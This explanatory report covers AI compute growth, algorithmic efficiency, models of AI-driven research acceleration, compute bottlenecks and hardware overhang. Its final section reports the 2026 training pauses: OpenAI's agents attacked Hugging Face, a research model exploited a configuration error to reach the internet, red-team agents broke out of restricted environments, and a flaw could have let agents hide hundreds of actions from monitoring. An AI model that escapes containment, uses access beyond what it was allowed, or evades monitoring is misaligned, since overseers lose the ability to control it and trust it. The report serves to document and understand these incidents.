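| Pre-training, small models | 1.5× | – |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5× | – |
| Inference on a science test, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| All stages of development, from time horizons | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10× | – |

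Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a fall in compute growth from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year would reduce the growth of effective compute from 12-fold to 7.5-fold a year and make its doubling time 23% longer. The doubling time would be 15% longer if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, and 36% longer if it grew 1.5-fold.

These figures hold only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the doubling time would be about 50% longer whatever the starting rate.

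There is evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute. In a 2025 study described by Tadepalli, researchers retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits grew with the size of the training run, and only the remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If developers stopped training larger models, they would lose much of the benefit of such scale-dependent changes.

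### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems could also find better algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or chips. The condition is:

**return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1**

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Algorithms and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, so they set the return to research at 1. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises the index by around 6.5 points. To pass the threshold, each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the authors estimate the actual figure at about 9%:

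1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

In this model, each round of improvement produces about 60% of the research gain needed to keep progress accelerating without extra inputs. The 9% is a rough average for the period since coding agents became available, and the authors think it is rising. METR's note on the work (2026) includes two of the authors' own caveats, that the calibration is "very loose" and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

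Tadepalli instead considers what would happen as AI came to do nearly all research tasks. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both have to improve. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. Efficiency gains alone would leave research limited by the tasks that still need humans.

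Tadepalli estimates one return for capability and another for efficiency, each of which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an acceleration, because the ranges come from noisy data on past progress. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency improvement affects the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

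The two studies are consistent. Both put the return to research at about 1, but Cunningham and colleagues also multiply it by AI's present contribution to research, which is still small. As that contribution grows, a feedback loop that is too weak now could become strong enough.

Direct tests suggest that AI's contribution was still limited in 2026. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to find more speedups, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test is demanding because people had already found many of the easier improvements, but developers' own systems are also well optimised.

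AI systems that do research also need chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Automated research may reduce the compute needed for a given model while greatly increasing a developer's total demand for compute.

### Whether research labour can replace experiments

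Even a very large number of AI researchers might make little progress if they couldn't test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. Tadepalli's model doesn't include experimental compute, so the 49% figure doesn't reflect this limit.

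How much limited compute slows AI progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, for example by choosing better experiments. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute brings smaller and smaller gains.

Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, research effort increases about 35-fold. If it is 1, research effort increases tenfold. At 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and at zero it doesn't increase at all.

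Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. One version of their model gave 2.58. Another gave −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

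The results differ because the two versions measure compute differently. The first counts the arithmetic available for research. That arithmetic became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can replace labour. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers need them.

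Neither result is strong evidence. The study has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and unreleased models as on final training runs. The assumption especially weakens the second version because it makes the number of large experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

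Whether compute limits the pace of AI progress may depend mainly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute predicts what will happen at full size, a developer can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. A fixed advantage like this speeds up research but doesn't remove the limit. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Evidence that many past innovations worked best at large scale suggests this will be hard, at least for pre-training.

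### Idle chips as a reserve

A stock of idle chips could in theory make AI progress sudden, because someone who discovered a much better way to train or run AI systems could immediately apply it to those chips. Writers on AI risk call this a hardware overhang.

About 29 million of the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 were running, and a new method could have used only those immediately. If 30% of them had no job, as assumed earlier, the reserve was about 9 million H100e.

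Whether a developer could use the 9 million would depend on what it wanted them for:

| | Training one large model | Running many separate agents or experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Power | On for the whole run | On when each job runs |
| Location | At one site or a few well-connected ones | Almost anywhere |
| Links | Fast connections between thousands of chips | Fast connections only within each job's group of chips |
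| Owner | Willing to give up a large block for weeks or months | Willing to rent small blocks, perhaps for hours |

Scattered idle chips are poorly suited to a large training run. They are more useful for running agents and small experiments, if each group of chips has enough memory for the model. Even then, some owners would need to keep their idle chips as spares.

Suppose a developer controls 15% of the world's powered chips, or 4.4 million H100e, and 30% of its chips are idle. Using all of them would multiply its working compute by 1.4, equal to three months of growth if its compute quadruples every year. If it could take over every idle powered chip in the world, its working compute would rise by a factor of 3.9, or about a year's growth.

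Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 met nearly all of these conditions. It added nearly a quarter to the compute the company had at the end of 2025, which isn't enough by itself to cause a sudden jump in AI progress.

A better method could have a much larger effect on chips that are already busy. If it did the same work with a tenth of the compute, it would match two and a half years of hardware growth at 2.5 times a year. It would apply to every chip running suitable work, so a sudden jump wouldn't require idle chips.

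A method that makes existing models cheaper to run could spread quickly as a software update, but a better training method would take longer because developers would have to train a new model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies training time, which can be months for each generation, as a major obstacle to very rapid progress, though it suggests possible ways around it.

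### The training pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, safety problems rather than a lack of chips delayed some of the most advanced training. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had already raised doubts about whether developers could contain their models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026).

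OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and setup mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet.

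OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the 11-day pause also covered internal use of the company's frontier models.

A developer that quadruples its compute annually adds about 4% in eleven days, the length of the pause, so the pause's direct effect was small compared with that of a deployment lag of three to six months. The new security measures may slow progress more in the long run if they slow experiments or prevent some of them, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate.

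A pause in training can also distort measurements of idle capacity. Chips reserved for the suspended training would look underused during those 11 days unless OpenAI gave them other work, even though better scheduling software could not have restarted it.

The Straits Times also reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.
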